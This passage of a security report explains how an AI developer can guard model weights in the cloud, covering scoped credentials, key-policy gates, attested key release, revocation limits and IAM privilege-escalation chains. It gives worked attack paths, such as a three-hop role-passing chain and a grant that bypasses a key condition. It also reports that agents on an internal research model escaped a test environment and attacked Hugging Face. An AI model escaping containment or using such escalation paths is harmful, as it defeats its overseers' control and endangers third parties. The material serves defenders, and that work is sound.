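Storage policies also cannot express a limit such as "one copy per restart", because they allow or refuse each request regardless of how many came before. Where a cloud's policy language can't express a constraint, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that change cloud systems, requires a proxy that checks each request before forwarding it. The example developer could similarly put a loader between the fleet and the bucket. The loader would deliver the weights to each new replica and refuse a second request. The replica would then hold no storage credential, but the weights would still be in its memory. Protecting them there would require other controls, such as limits on outbound data volume and rules on encryption keys.

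### Cutting a role down for one run

AWS's equivalent of the Credential Access Boundary is the session policy, which the caller submits when requesting temporary credentials for a role. The credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the evaluation role can read every checkpoint and the session policy allows reading only the checkpoints from run 42, the job can read only those.

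If the evaluation job requests its own credentials, an attacker inside it can omit the session policy and receive the role's full permissions. EKS Pod Identity avoids this by applying the policy itself. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* explains that an administrator attaches the policy to the pairing of a Kubernetes service account and a role. Each service account can have only one such pairing, so two evaluations that run at once on different checkpoints need two service accounts. For up to ten seconds after a policy change, pods may still receive credentials with the old permissions. Session policies in EKS Pod Identity also cannot be combined with the tags described earlier, so the developer has to choose between the two for each service account.

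Another option is a token broker, which Google describes as the common pattern for narrowed tokens. The broker holds wide access and gives each job a token for only the files it needs. This works well as long as nobody takes over the broker, whose wide access makes it one of the most valuable identities in the company. Google Cloud can narrow tokens only for storage, according to its *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, so a job that uses other services needs a separate credential for them.

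### Limits that survive a mistake

Session policies are temporary, and somebody can always edit the role. AWS offers two longer-lasting limits. A permissions boundary limits what a role can do, whatever permissions engineers later attach to it. An organization-wide service control policy does the same for every identity in the organization's member accounts, including each account's root user.

For permissions attached to the role itself, the layers combine as

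effective permissions = (*P* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) \ *D*,

where *P* is what the role's own policies allow, *B* the boundary, *S* the session policy, *O* the organization-wide limit and *D* the set of explicit denials. An action must be in all of the first four sets and not in *D*. The developer could use *O* to stop everyone except one administrator role from editing the lifecycle rule or the policy on the weights bucket.

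Permissions in a bucket's policy complicate this. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that within one account, either the role's policy or the bucket's policy can grant access alone. It adds that for some kinds of principal, a permission in the bucket's policy can take effect even when the boundary or session policy doesn't allow the action. An explicit denial still blocks the action in those cases, which is another reason for the last column of the permission table.

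Research and production are safer in separate accounts. Within one account, a single mistaken grant in either the role's policy or the bucket's policy can expose released weights to a research job. Across accounts, AWS requires both policies to allow the request, so exposing the weights would take two mistakes. Separate accounts also let the developer apply a stricter organization-level policy to production while researchers continue to create and delete buckets freely.

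### What the narrowing costs

The main way to narrow permissions is to give each job its own identity, rather than one identity per team. Podala Narasimha recommends this for AI agents on Kubernetes and rules out using the default service account. On AWS, an account can have 1,000 roles by default and at most 10,000, a limit that AWS (2026) raised from 5,000 in May. A developer that starts 200 jobs a day and creates a role for each would reach the higher limit in 50 days, so it needs software that deletes each role when its job ends. That software needs permission to create and delete roles, so its own identity would be dangerous if compromised.

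Policies also have size limits. An AWS session policy can have at most 2,048 characters. Each run folder in the example bucket takes about 41 characters, so a session policy can list fewer than 50 folders. A managed policy, a reusable policy that an administrator attaches to roles, can have 6,144 characters, enough for fewer than 150 folders. An engineer who runs out of space will probably replace the list with an asterisk. In August, AWS (2026) doubled the default number of managed policies per role to 20, and a role can have 25 on request. Twenty-five full-length policies contain more than 150,000 characters, which nobody will review properly.

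Issuing narrow credentials also takes time. Sending one request at a time, He and Yu measured a median of 47 milliseconds for a narrowed AWS credential, and 158 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. This delay hardly matters to a training job that runs for weeks. But AWS began to reject their prototype's requests above 240 a second. At that rate, a broker would need about 42 seconds to supply a serving fleet of 10,000 replicas that all restart at once. AWS's published default limit is 600 requests a second, which the broker would share with other software in the same account and region.

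Failed runs are the problem with small permission sets that engineers notice most. If a training job on 8,000 processors tries to save its first checkpoint after an hour, and the save fails because its writer lacks a permission, the job has wasted 8,000 processor-hours. The developer can avoid this by having the writer save a tiny test file in the first minute of each run. The writer can't delete the file afterwards, so it will stay in the run's folder.

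## Key management policies as a gate on encrypted checkpoints

The example developer can encrypt its checkpoint files and restrict who may use the key, so that every read requires permission to use the key as well as access to the file. An overly broad storage policy would then not expose the weights by itself. This protection depends mostly on who can change access to the key, and partly on encryption settings that are easy to overlook.

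### Envelope encryption

A cloud key service keeps master keys in hardware and never releases them. Sending it a 2-terabyte checkpoint to encrypt would be impractical, so storage services use two keys. A data key of 32 bytes encrypts the file, and the master key encrypts only the data key. AWS describes what its storage service, S3, and its key service, KMS, do when the checkpoint writer uploads a file:

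1. S3 requests a new data key from KMS.
2. KMS generates the data key, encrypts a copy of it under the master key, and sends S3 both versions.
3. S3 encrypts the checkpoint with the plaintext data key, then removes that key from memory.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted checkpoint.

When the evaluation reader requests the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key back to KMS, receives the plaintext version, decrypts the checkpoint and delivers it. The reader never handles either key, but S3 calls KMS on the reader's behalf, so the reader needs both `s3:GetObject` on the file and `kms:Decrypt` on the master key.

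Many encrypted buckets have no such second check. S3 has encrypted all new uploads since January 2023, but by default it uses keys that it manages itself, so the storage permission alone is enough. To write its own key policy, the developer has to create its own key, which AWS calls a customer managed key. The bucket's policy should also refuse uploads encrypted under any other key. Otherwise, if an upload requests KMS encryption without specifying a key, S3 may use the account's AWS managed key, and the developer's key policy won't cover that file.

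Engineers should specify the key by its full identifier. If they use an alias (a short name for a key), KMS looks it up in the account of whoever makes the request. A writer in the research account could then encrypt a file in the production bucket with the research account's key.

### How KMS decides a request

No identity has any permission on a new key by default, not even the account's root user, according to AWS. For an identity in the same account as the key, the rules combine as

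allowed requests = ((*K* ∪ (*A* ∩ *P*) ∪ *R*) ∩ *O*) \ *D*.

Here *K* is what the key policy allows the identity directly, *A* what the key policy lets the account allow through ordinary role policies, *P* what the role's own policies allow, and *R* what grants allow. *O* is the organization-wide limit and *D* the set of explicit denials, as before. (Session policies and permissions boundaries can narrow the result further.)

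An identity can therefore get access in three ways, and blocking one leaves the other two open.

The default setting leaves the middle one, *A* ∩ *P*, open. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, a key created through the programming interface gets a single statement, which lets role policies in the account allow every operation on the key. Anyone who can edit those policies can then grant access to the key, and a role that already allows all actions on all resources has access without any change. The developer can add a condition, published by AWS, that keeps the root user's access but prevents role policies from allowing use of the key. Deleting the statement also works but is riskier. If the policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, the developer has to ask AWS support to restore access to the key.

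When a key and an identity are in different accounts, AWS generally requires the key policy to allow the identity's account and a policy in that account to allow the identity. Cross-account access to buckets has the same two requirements.

A grant gives one identity permission to use one key, but it cannot deny access. AWS services often use grants for temporary access because software can create and delete them without editing a policy.

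Each encryption request can include an encryption context, a set of unencrypted labels that KMS ties to the encrypted data key. Decryption fails if the decryption request doesn't supply the same labels. By default, S3 uses the file's full name as the label. A condition on the label in the key policy can therefore let the evaluation reader decrypt only one run's checkpoints, even if all runs share a master key.

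An uploading program can add its own labels, such as a model's name. S3 stores these labels and sends them to KMS automatically on later reads, so they don't work as passwords. A policy can still test for them, but a copy loses them unless the copying program supplies them again. If the developer denies access to files labeled "restricted", copying a checkpoint without the label removes the restriction. Allowing access only to files labeled "approved for evaluation" is safer, because a copy without the label is unreadable.

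Google Cloud works differently in two ways. First, its key service has no separate key policy. Permissions come from the same kind of policy as everywhere else in Google Cloud, and an identity with a decryption role on a whole project can decrypt with every key in it. Second, when Cloud Storage encrypts a bucket with the customer's key, a service account belonging to Cloud Storage uses the key, so the identity reading the file needs no permission on the key.

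On Google Cloud, the developer can use the key to shut off access to a whole bucket, but the key doesn't stop an identity that was given storage permission by mistake. To check each reader, the developer would have to encrypt checkpoints before uploading them and have each job call the key service directly. The developer can easily test whether the key restricts readers by trying to read a test file with an identity that has storage access but no rights on the key.

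### A storage mistake that the key policy catches

Suppose an engineer has repaired a failed evaluation of run 42 by letting the evaluation reader read the whole bucket. The developer's key policy contains this statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/eval-42"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {
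      "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn":
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/runs/42/*"
    }
  }
}
```

In a key policy, the asterisk after `Resource` refers only to the key the policy is attached to. The condition requires the file's name to start with the name of run 42's folder.

An attacker inside the evaluation job now requests a checkpoint from run 57. The storage policy mistakenly allows it, so S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS with the file's name as context. The name begins with `runs/57/`, so the statement doesn't apply. If nothing else allows the request, KMS refuses it and the attacker gets an error instead of the checkpoint.

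With the default key policy, the outcome would depend on which permissions the engineer attached to the role. Storage permissions alone would not let the role use the key, but administrator permissions, which people tend to grant when they are under pressure to fix a failing job, would.

### Large files and bucket-level keys

Checkpoint writers need more key permissions than one might expect:

| Operation | Storage permission | Key permission |
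| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | `s3:GetObject` | `kms:Decrypt` |
| Upload a file in one request | `s3:PutObject` | `kms:GenerateDataKey` |
| Upload a file in parts | `s3:PutObject` | `kms:GenerateDataKey` and `kms:Decrypt` |

S3 encrypts the later parts of an upload with the key already in use for that file, so it has to decrypt the stored data key. Many tools split large files automatically, as AWS points out in a support article about the resulting errors. A tiny test file at the start of a training run goes up in one request, so it succeeds even if the job lacks decrypt permission, and the first real checkpoint fails an hour later. To catch the problem, the test file has to be big enough for the tool to split it.

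So a writer that uploads in parts can pass the key check for reading as well as writing, and only the storage policy keeps it from reading old checkpoints. A condition on the file name can at least limit its `kms:Decrypt` permission to files from its own run. The developer could also avoid multipart uploads by turning off automatic splitting and saving the checkpoint as smaller files. S3 accepts up to 5 gigabytes in one request, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint would need at least 400 files. Training programs often save one file per processor anyway, which makes this more practical.

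Without bucket-level keys, S3 calls KMS for every request on an encrypted file. If 10,000 serving replicas each load a model stored in 400 files, that makes at least 4 million calls. With bucket-level keys turned on, S3 obtains a temporary key for the bucket and derives data keys from it, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent.

According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, using a Bucket Key changes the encryption context to the name of the bucket, and KMS's logs record the bucket instead of the file. The condition in the statement above then no longer matches, so the evaluation reader loses access even to run 42. If an engineer fixes this by putting the bucket's name in the condition, the evaluation reader gets permission to decrypt every checkpoint in that bucket that the same master key protects.

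S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester and treats different roles as different requesters, so an identity that never had permission on the master key should still fail to decrypt the checkpoint. But later requests that use the bucket-level key don't go through the key policy. If the developer removes the evaluation reader's permission, reads may continue until the bucket-level key expires. AWS describes that key's lifetime only as limited.

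The savings are probably worth it for the released model, which has one audience and heavy traffic. For research checkpoints, it is better to leave the option off or to use it with a separate master key for each run. The bucket setting is only a default, which an upload request can override.

### How a grant or an administrator undoes the gate

Go back to the attacker who couldn't read run 57. Suppose the developer also has a deployment tool whose role policy includes `kms:CreateGrant`, and that the key policy lets role policies take effect. AWS explains that an identity with this permission from a policy can grant operations that it cannot perform itself. The attack takes three steps:

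1. The attacker takes over the deployment tool, which has no right to decrypt anything.
2. Using the tool's credentials, the attacker creates a grant that lets the evaluation reader decrypt with the master key, without any condition on the file name.
3. A few seconds later, or occasionally a few minutes, the evaluation job requests run 57's checkpoint again. The storage policy is still too broad, KMS finds the grant, and the read succeeds.

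A grant adds a permission without changing any policy. An engineer who reviews the key policy and every role policy will therefore miss the new permission unless they also list the key's grants, of which there can be 50,000.

Denying `kms:CreateGrant` to everyone except the few roles that need it is more effective than explicitly denying the evaluation reader every file outside run 42. A denial in the key policy overrides grants, so denying the reader access would work for that identity, but the attacker could direct the grant at a different one that can read the bucket. A tool that has to delegate access can receive its right to create grants through a grant instead of a policy, so that it can pass on only the operations it received, under conditions at least as strict. By default, AWS's console also lets ordinary users of a key create grants only for AWS services.

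Key administrators are harder to constrain. The console's default policy doesn't let them decrypt, but it lets them edit the key policy and create grants, and AWS warns that they can therefore give themselves any permission on the key. An attacker with an administrator's credentials needs only one extra request to gain permission to decrypt. The default policy also lets administrators schedule the key for deletion. Append-only storage doesn't protect against this, because the checkpoints would remain but nobody could read them. AWS imposes a waiting period of at least a week before deletion, which gives someone time to notice.

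None of the example developer's five identities needs any of these rights. The rights belong to a separate role for people, and the organization-wide limit prevents every other identity from changing the key policy.

### Why encryption does nothing against an authorized read

Encryption at rest protects against a stolen disk or a discarded backup. With a well-written key policy, it also protects against the storage mistake above. It does not stop an identity that has permission both to read the file and to use its key, because the system is supposed to decrypt the file for that identity.

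trackr.live makes this point about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attacker took a signing key from a Kubernetes Secret. Amazon's Kubernetes service encrypts these objects by default from version 1.28 on, but the attacker didn't read them from a disk. It requested them from the API server, which decrypts them for any identity with permission to read them.

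The example's serving fleet needs both permissions at all times, so encryption at rest doesn't protect the released model from an attacker inside a replica.

### Releasing a key only to a measured machine

Attested key release ties decryption to the software that is running as well as to the identity. AWS supports it for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments inside a virtual machine, and, through a feature called NitroTPM, for virtual machines themselves. For an enclave, it works roughly like this:

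1. The platform computes a hash of the software image that the enclave starts from. This is its measurement.
2. The program inside creates a key pair and obtains an attestation document, signed by the platform, with the measurement and the public key.
3. The program sends the document to KMS along with the encrypted data key.
4. KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a condition in the key policy.
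5. If they match, KMS encrypts its reply under the public key in the document, so only the program inside can read the data key.

A request without a valid document fails the condition, according to AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves*. A thief who stole the serving fleet's credentials could therefore download the encrypted weights but not decrypt them elsewhere. If an attacker altered the image in the build system, its measurement would change and its requests would also fail.

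Requiring attestation doesn't work with the S3 encryption described so far, because S3 makes the decryption request and has no attestation document to attach. The developer would have to encrypt released weights before uploading them, and each replica would have to decrypt its own copy.

Enclaves also have no access to graphics processors, so they can't serve a large model. NitroTPM is the more plausible choice, and AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* documents a policy condition for its measurements. But this protects the virtual machine as a whole, so it doesn't keep out anyone who can log in to that machine as an administrator. The developer would need a machine image that doesn't allow administrator logins.

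Several mistakes can defeat the attestation check. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for misconfigurations, flags any key meant for enclaves if even one statement allows decryption without the attestation condition. AWS's default key policy contains such a statement. Grants can also let unattested requests through. AWS's *Creating grants* lists two kinds of condition that a grant can carry, one on the encryption context and one on the AWS resource behind the request. Neither covers attestation, so the key policy should explicitly deny unattested requests. Software updates create another risk because each one changes the measurement. If the CI builder may update the key policy to match, an attacker who controls the builder can approve a malicious image.

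AWS's documentation is good evidence of what KMS checks, but much weaker evidence that a large serving fleet can run this way. That depends on how the weights are protected after they move to the GPUs and on how quickly thousands of replicas can restart. Outside testing of a working deployment would help settle both questions. Even then, the measurement covers only the software a machine started with, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved serving program can read the decrypted weights.

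### What revocation leaves behind

After an intrusion, the developer may want to disable the master key. New requests to use it then fail almost at once, but programs that already have a decrypted data key keep working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual machine. The hardware holds the data key while the disk is attached, so reads and writes continue. The failure appears only when somebody detaches the disk and tries to attach it again, which can be months later, according to AWS's security blog. A checkpoint on such a disk remains readable to anyone who controls the machine.

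In the example, the serving fleet would keep answering requests with the weights in memory, but would shrink as replicas restarted and failed to load the model. The training job would run until its next save. A thief who had already downloaded a checkpoint could still use it, because S3 decrypts files before sending them.

Deleting a single grant usually takes effect within five minutes, which is long enough to transfer another 375 gigabytes at 10 gigabits a second. Routine key rotation doesn't revoke access, because KMS keeps the old key material to decrypt existing files.

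Rekeying goes further, and there are two ways to do it. The developer can decrypt each data key and encrypt it again under a new master key, which is quick because it involves only 32 bytes per file. Or the developer can re-encrypt the files themselves with new data keys, which means reading and rewriting everything. For the 2.9 petabytes from a 60-day run, that would take almost 27 days over a single 10-gigabit link. Only the slower procedure helps if a thief has both a data key and access to the encrypted files. With either procedure, the new master key starts without any of the old key's grants, so forgotten permissions disappear once the old copies are gone.

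After agents running on one of its internal research models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the model family's workloads and locked down the weights by July 23, 2026, according to its technical report. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and "began rekeying them". In its account of the response, OpenAI doesn't explain how it rekeyed the checkpoints or whether it finished.

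Stopping the workloads cleared the weights from memory, which changing a key could not have done. Finding every checkpoint seems to have been harder. OpenAI identified and shut down another one, which had seen little traffic, on July 29, six days after the lockdown. A single master key for each model family would help, because disabling it blocks new reads of every copy encrypted under it, including any not yet found. It would not block a copy that a researcher had saved under a different key.

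## Demonstrated privilege escalation through impersonation and role passing

Storage and key policies allow or deny each request based on the identity that makes it. An attacker whose identity lacks a permission can therefore try to act as another identity that has it. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, a term that also covers an identity editing its own permissions.

### The confused deputy

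*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example from the late 1970s, involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

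The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license for the directory, and could not specify which applied to which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have supplied one for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

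Cloud services that run customers' code are deputies too. For example, when a researcher requests a machine from a notebook service, the machine runs under a role that may have permissions the researcher lacks. Cloud providers therefore have to check whether the researcher is allowed to use that role.

### Role passing and impersonation

On AWS, this check is for a permission called `iam:PassRole`. AWS says the permission lets an identity pass permissions to a service by configuring a resource, such as a virtual machine, with a role. Tenable's *Auditing iam:PassRole* explains that AWS checks for it automatically when somebody creates the resource. If the check succeeds, anyone who controls the code on the new machine can use the role's rights.

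To escalate privileges this way, an attacker needs `iam:PassRole`, permission to create a job and run their own code in it, and a role whose trust policy allows the service to assume it. They can then gain at most the permissions of the most privileged role they can pass. Bishop Fox, a security company, notes that `iam:PassRole` with a wildcard lets a user pass any role in the environment, including privileged ones.

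Impersonation is more direct, because the attacker requests credentials for the other identity without starting a job.

| Mechanism | AWS | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role passing: attach an identity to a job | `iam:PassRole`, plus permission to create the job | `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, plus permission to create the job |
| Impersonation: obtain the identity's credentials | `sts:AssumeRole`, if the role's trust policy allows the caller | `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` |

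Kubernetes' TokenRequest permission belongs in the second row as well.

An attacker can sometimes avoid the check on role passing by taking over a job that already has a role. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* demonstrates attacks with and without role passing on SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service. In the first, the attacker passes a role to a new notebook and opens it. In the second, the attacker opens an existing notebook and gets its role, which requires only permission to open notebooks that already exist. Even careful restrictions on `iam:PassRole` don't prevent the second attack if every researcher can open every notebook.

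### The escalation graph

These relationships form a graph. Each identity is a node, and an edge runs from *i* to *j* if whoever controls *i* can become *j*. Each resource is an end node, with an edge from every identity that can read or change it. The blast radius of *i* is then the set of nodes reachable from *i*:

*B*(*i*) = { *x* : a path leads from *i* to *x* }.

The attacker's permissions are the union of *G*(*j*), the set of permissions identity *j* holds, over every *j* in *B*(*i*), including *i* itself.

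If the edges are fixed, a computer can find *B*(*i*) quickly by following them outward from *i*. This is harder in real accounts for two reasons.

Some edges need a combination of permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) gives the example of an identity that can change the code of functions on Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand. This permission gains the attacker nothing if no function exists, the function has no role, or nothing ever runs it. An attacker who also controls a second identity that can run the function doesn't have to wait for something else to run it. The search therefore has to test each edge against everything the attacker holds so far, not just the node where the edge starts.

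Attackers can also change the graph as they go by creating roles or rewriting policies, and these changes can remove rights as well as add them. *CloudLens* (2024) models attacks as permissions flowing between identities and proves that finding an attack path in this model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every case. The search can still be feasible for real companies' accounts, as the timings below show.

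### Three hops from a notebook to a checkpoint

Suppose the example developer runs its notebooks and data-processing jobs on SageMaker, under the following roles. The last role is the evaluation reader for run 42.

| Role | Relevant rights | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `notebook-user` | Create notebooks and pass `notebook-role` to them | Lets researchers open a notebook |
| `notebook-role` | Read training data; start processing jobs and pass them any role named `batch-*` | Cleaning and tokenizing data |
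| `batch-evals` | Read test questions; assume `eval-42` | Checks that a checkpoint is complete before the nightly evaluation |
| `eval-42` | Read and decrypt run 42's checkpoints | Runs the evaluation |

An attacker who has taken over a researcher's account can reach the checkpoint in three hops:

1. The attacker creates a notebook with `notebook-role` attached. The notebook's code can now use that role.
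2. From the notebook, the attacker starts a processing job and passes it `batch-evals`. The name matches the pattern, and the role trusts SageMaker because its normal jobs run there.
3. Code in the processing job assumes `eval-42`, whose trust policy lists `batch-evals`, and requests the checkpoint.

The storage policy and the key policy both allow the final request because it comes from `eval-42`. The network condition on the evaluation reader would block the request if the processing job ran outside the evaluation network. But `batch-evals` normally works in that network, so the attacker can start a job there too unless a policy restricts where `notebook-role` can start jobs.

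Each policy looks harmless on its own. None includes administrator rights, and only the last involves reading weights. The wildcard in the second row was reasonable when it matched only `batch-clean` and `batch-tokenize`. The escalation path appeared when the evaluation team created a role whose name happened to start with `batch-`. Nobody edited the rights of `notebook-user` or `notebook-role`, so a reviewer who looks only at changed policies would see one new role with modest permissions.

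Counting each identity's excess permissions separately is misleading here. `notebook-user` has none, since researchers need to open notebooks, and `notebook-role` has only one, which lets it pass a role it shouldn't be able to pass. Because of that permission, an attacker who compromises any researcher's account could reach a model's weights.

### Catalogues and the scanners that use them

Most published work on AWS lists individual escalation steps. In 2018, Rhino Security Labs described 21 methods and the permissions each requires. Some let an identity rewrite its own policy. Others let it create a password or access key for another user, change a role's trust policy, or pass a role to a new job. Rhino does not consider these vulnerabilities in AWS, because they depend on how customers configure their accounts.

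PMapper, an open-source tool by Erik Steringer, looks for such paths in a real account. IAM Vulnerable, released in 2021, sets up deliberately insecure roles for people to practice on. Its creator ran four open-source scanners against the 31 paths it supported, and they found between 14 and 22.

The same researcher later built Pathfinding.cloud at Datadog Security Labs. At its release in December 2025, it listed 65 paths, of which 27 (42 percent) were not detected by any open-source tool in the evaluation. One of the paths that PMapper missed involves passing a role to a code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for AI agents. New services keep adding paths like this. At the fwd:cloudsec conference in June 2026, a speaker reported finding over a dozen new AWS paths with an AI-driven workflow, using automated tests to discard the ones the AI had made up.

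haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five scanners in April:

| Scanner | Paths detected, of 57 |
| --- | --- |
| cloud-audit | 53 |
| Prowler | 37 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 |
| PMapper | 19 |
| CloudFox | 4 |

The author makes cloud-audit, and 25 of the 57 paths came from that tool's own catalogue, a bias the author points out. On the other 32 paths, Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit found 28. So the ranking depends on who wrote the test, but no scanner found every path in either set.

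These scores measure how well a tool recognizes known techniques. They don't measure how many companies have a path an attacker could use.

### Model checking at a bank

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a program that searches for whole chains of attack steps. The program translates an organization's policies and the effects of actions, such as creating a role, into true-or-false formulas. A solver then checks whether an attacker could reach a chosen target in one step, then in two, and so on. The model assumes that the attacker knows which resources exist, and it ignores network restrictions.

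In the worked example, a role can manage any role whose name starts with `dept2/`, except itself, and only `dept1/` roles can read a classified bucket. The exception doesn't prevent escalation, because the role can create a second `dept2/` role, give it storage permissions, and assume it. The bucket's policy still blocks the new role from reading the files, so the new role deletes that policy and then reads them. The escalation takes five steps, and none of the policies involved grants full access to everything.

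To measure speed, Shevrin and Margalit planted weaknesses in data from nearly 100 AWS accounts at a large financial institution. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the faster version of the program found planted chains of one to five steps in under 40 seconds. Finding a two-step chain took 63 seconds across ten accounts and about six and a half minutes across 80. Both times are longer than the "under a minute" given in the abstract for tens of accounts, but they are short enough to run the program before a policy change takes effect.

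They also gave the tool to a cloud security team, which used it on pre-production data from Citi, the bank where Shevrin worked. The team made 141 requests, for example to check whether anyone unexpected could read a certain bucket. Of these, 99 returned at least one way to reach the target, and 42 returned none within ten steps. About 60 percent of the results had only one step, and some of those involved identities that were supposed to have access. Only two chains had five steps.

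Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing all the account numbers, so its denial had no effect. Changing a single policy was usually enough to block most of the paths to a target.

This is better evidence than a list of techniques, because the weaknesses in the second test were real. But it covers only one bank's pre-production accounts and targets that the bank's engineers chose. Shevrin and Margalit warn that their figures can't be used to judge how common these actions or chain lengths are elsewhere.

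### Managed machine-learning platforms

On a managed platform, the cloud provider often chooses the identity that a job runs under. Google's Vertex AI uses service agents, accounts that Google creates and manages so that a service can act in a customer's project. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined them in *ModeLeak* and again in *Double Agents*. *Double Agent*, a post by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) for the security company XM Cyber, identified two further routes to privilege escalation. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined the roles that AWS services create or recommend during setup.

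| Demonstration | Starting point | What the attacker gained | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 42, November 2024 | Permission to create a custom training job | Read and write access to all storage buckets in the project | Google fixed it |
| Unit 42, November 2024 | A malicious model that somebody deploys | Copies of every deployed model in the project | Google fixed it |
| Aqua Security, May 2025 | A malicious model that somebody loads in SageMaker | Read and write access to nearly all storage in the account | AWS narrowed the default roles |
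| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Read-only access to a project with a Ray cluster | Read and write access to storage and databases | Google: "working as intended" |
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Permission to update an AI agent | Stored files, chat sessions and the agent's memories | Google: "working as intended" |
| Unit 42, March 2026 | A malicious AI agent that somebody deploys | Read access to all storage buckets in the project | Google revised its documentation and recommends a custom account |

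All three companies sell products that look for such problems, so they have a reason to publicize them. But the demonstrations are specific enough to check, and the vendors disputed the severity more than the facts.

In the first demonstration, the single permission `aiplatform.customJobs.create` was enough to reach a powerful identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. Google closed that route in 2024 but left the powerful identity in place. Fourteen months later, Shparaga and Hasson reached a service agent of the same name through Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work over many machines. The console gave users with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role a link to an interactive shell on the cluster's main machine, where they had full administrator rights.

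The second demonstration is the most worrying for anyone protecting weights. The service account behind the deployed model had read-only permissions, and Unit 42's attempts to create or change anything failed. Those permissions were still enough to copy the other models, including the adapters (the extra weights that fine-tuning produces) of fine-tuned language models, even though Google's console had disabled the export button for those models.

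Shparaga and Hasson also tried to move from the Custom Code Service Agent to other service accounts. The agent has the `getAccessToken` permission, which should allow this, but the stolen token had a limited scope, a separate restriction on which services it can call, and this blocked the attempt. A graph built only from roles would include edges that fail in practice, so important paths are worth testing.

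Aqua's demonstration went in the opposite direction and revealed edges that a search for role passing would miss. Its malicious model ran code as soon as SageMaker loaded it, and the default role could write to any bucket. The code altered scripts that Glue, an AWS data-processing service, would later run under its own role. An identity that can write to a file can therefore act as any identity that executes the file. Of the example developer's five identities, the CI builder has such an edge to the training job and the serving fleet.

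Unit 42 showed that an attacker may not need an identity in the victim's project. Vulnerable versions of the Vertex AI SDK uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name without checking who owned it. An attacker could create that bucket first, then replace the uploaded model with a malicious one before the victim deployed it.

The vendors' fixes don't necessarily reach old installations. AWS narrowed the roles that SageMaker, Glue and another data service create, and emailed affected customers to tell them to restrict existing ones. A SageMaker role from 2024 may therefore still have its original permissions. Aqua found the same problem in Ray, which gave its default AWS role full access to storage. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua by the time Aqua published. Google had forwarded the Vertex AI findings of January 2026 to its product team without promising a fix. By the time Unit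 42 published in March, Google had changed how developers deploy agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer run.

### Cutting the edges

The cheapest repair in the three-hop example is to replace the wildcard in `notebook-role` with a list:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/batch-clean",
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/batch-tokenize"
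  ],
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"}
  }
}
```

The condition restricts which service can receive the role. For example, it would stop the notebook from passing `batch-clean` to an ordinary virtual machine. It would not have stopped the attack by itself, because `batch-evals` also runs on SageMaker. The list of names therefore matters more here. On Google Cloud, the developer should grant `actAs` and `getAccessToken` on individual service accounts, because granting either on a project covers every service account in it.

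The third hop is also worth fixing. `batch-evals` only needs to check whether a checkpoint is complete, but it assumes a role that can read the whole checkpoint. If the checkpoint writer saved a small file after finishing each checkpoint, `batch-evals` could be given permission to read only that file. Some edges have to stay, however. Whatever starts the evaluation jobs can in effect act as the evaluation reader, unless it can start only approved images with fixed commands.

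Replacing default accounts limits what an attacker gains on a managed platform. After the March 2026 findings, Google recommended giving each agent a custom service account with only the rights it needs. This also restores a permission check, because the person deploying the agent normally needs `actAs` on the custom account. With the default service agent in *ModeLeak*, permission to create a job was enough. Deleting unused roles also limits an attacker's options. Tenable says most of the customer environments it encounters have "a ton" of unused, highly privileged roles, and each is a possible target for role passing.

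Finally, the developer can search the graph before each policy change takes effect, compare the blast radius of every identity with and without the change, and block the change if it would make a checkpoint newly reachable. The search has to run when somebody creates a role as well as when somebody edits one, or it would have missed `batch-evals`. *SkyEye* (2025) argues that commercial tools for checking cloud configurations flag single mistakes well, such as an overly permissive policy, but often can't model chains. Some tools now try to, and Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes a graph search of this kind.

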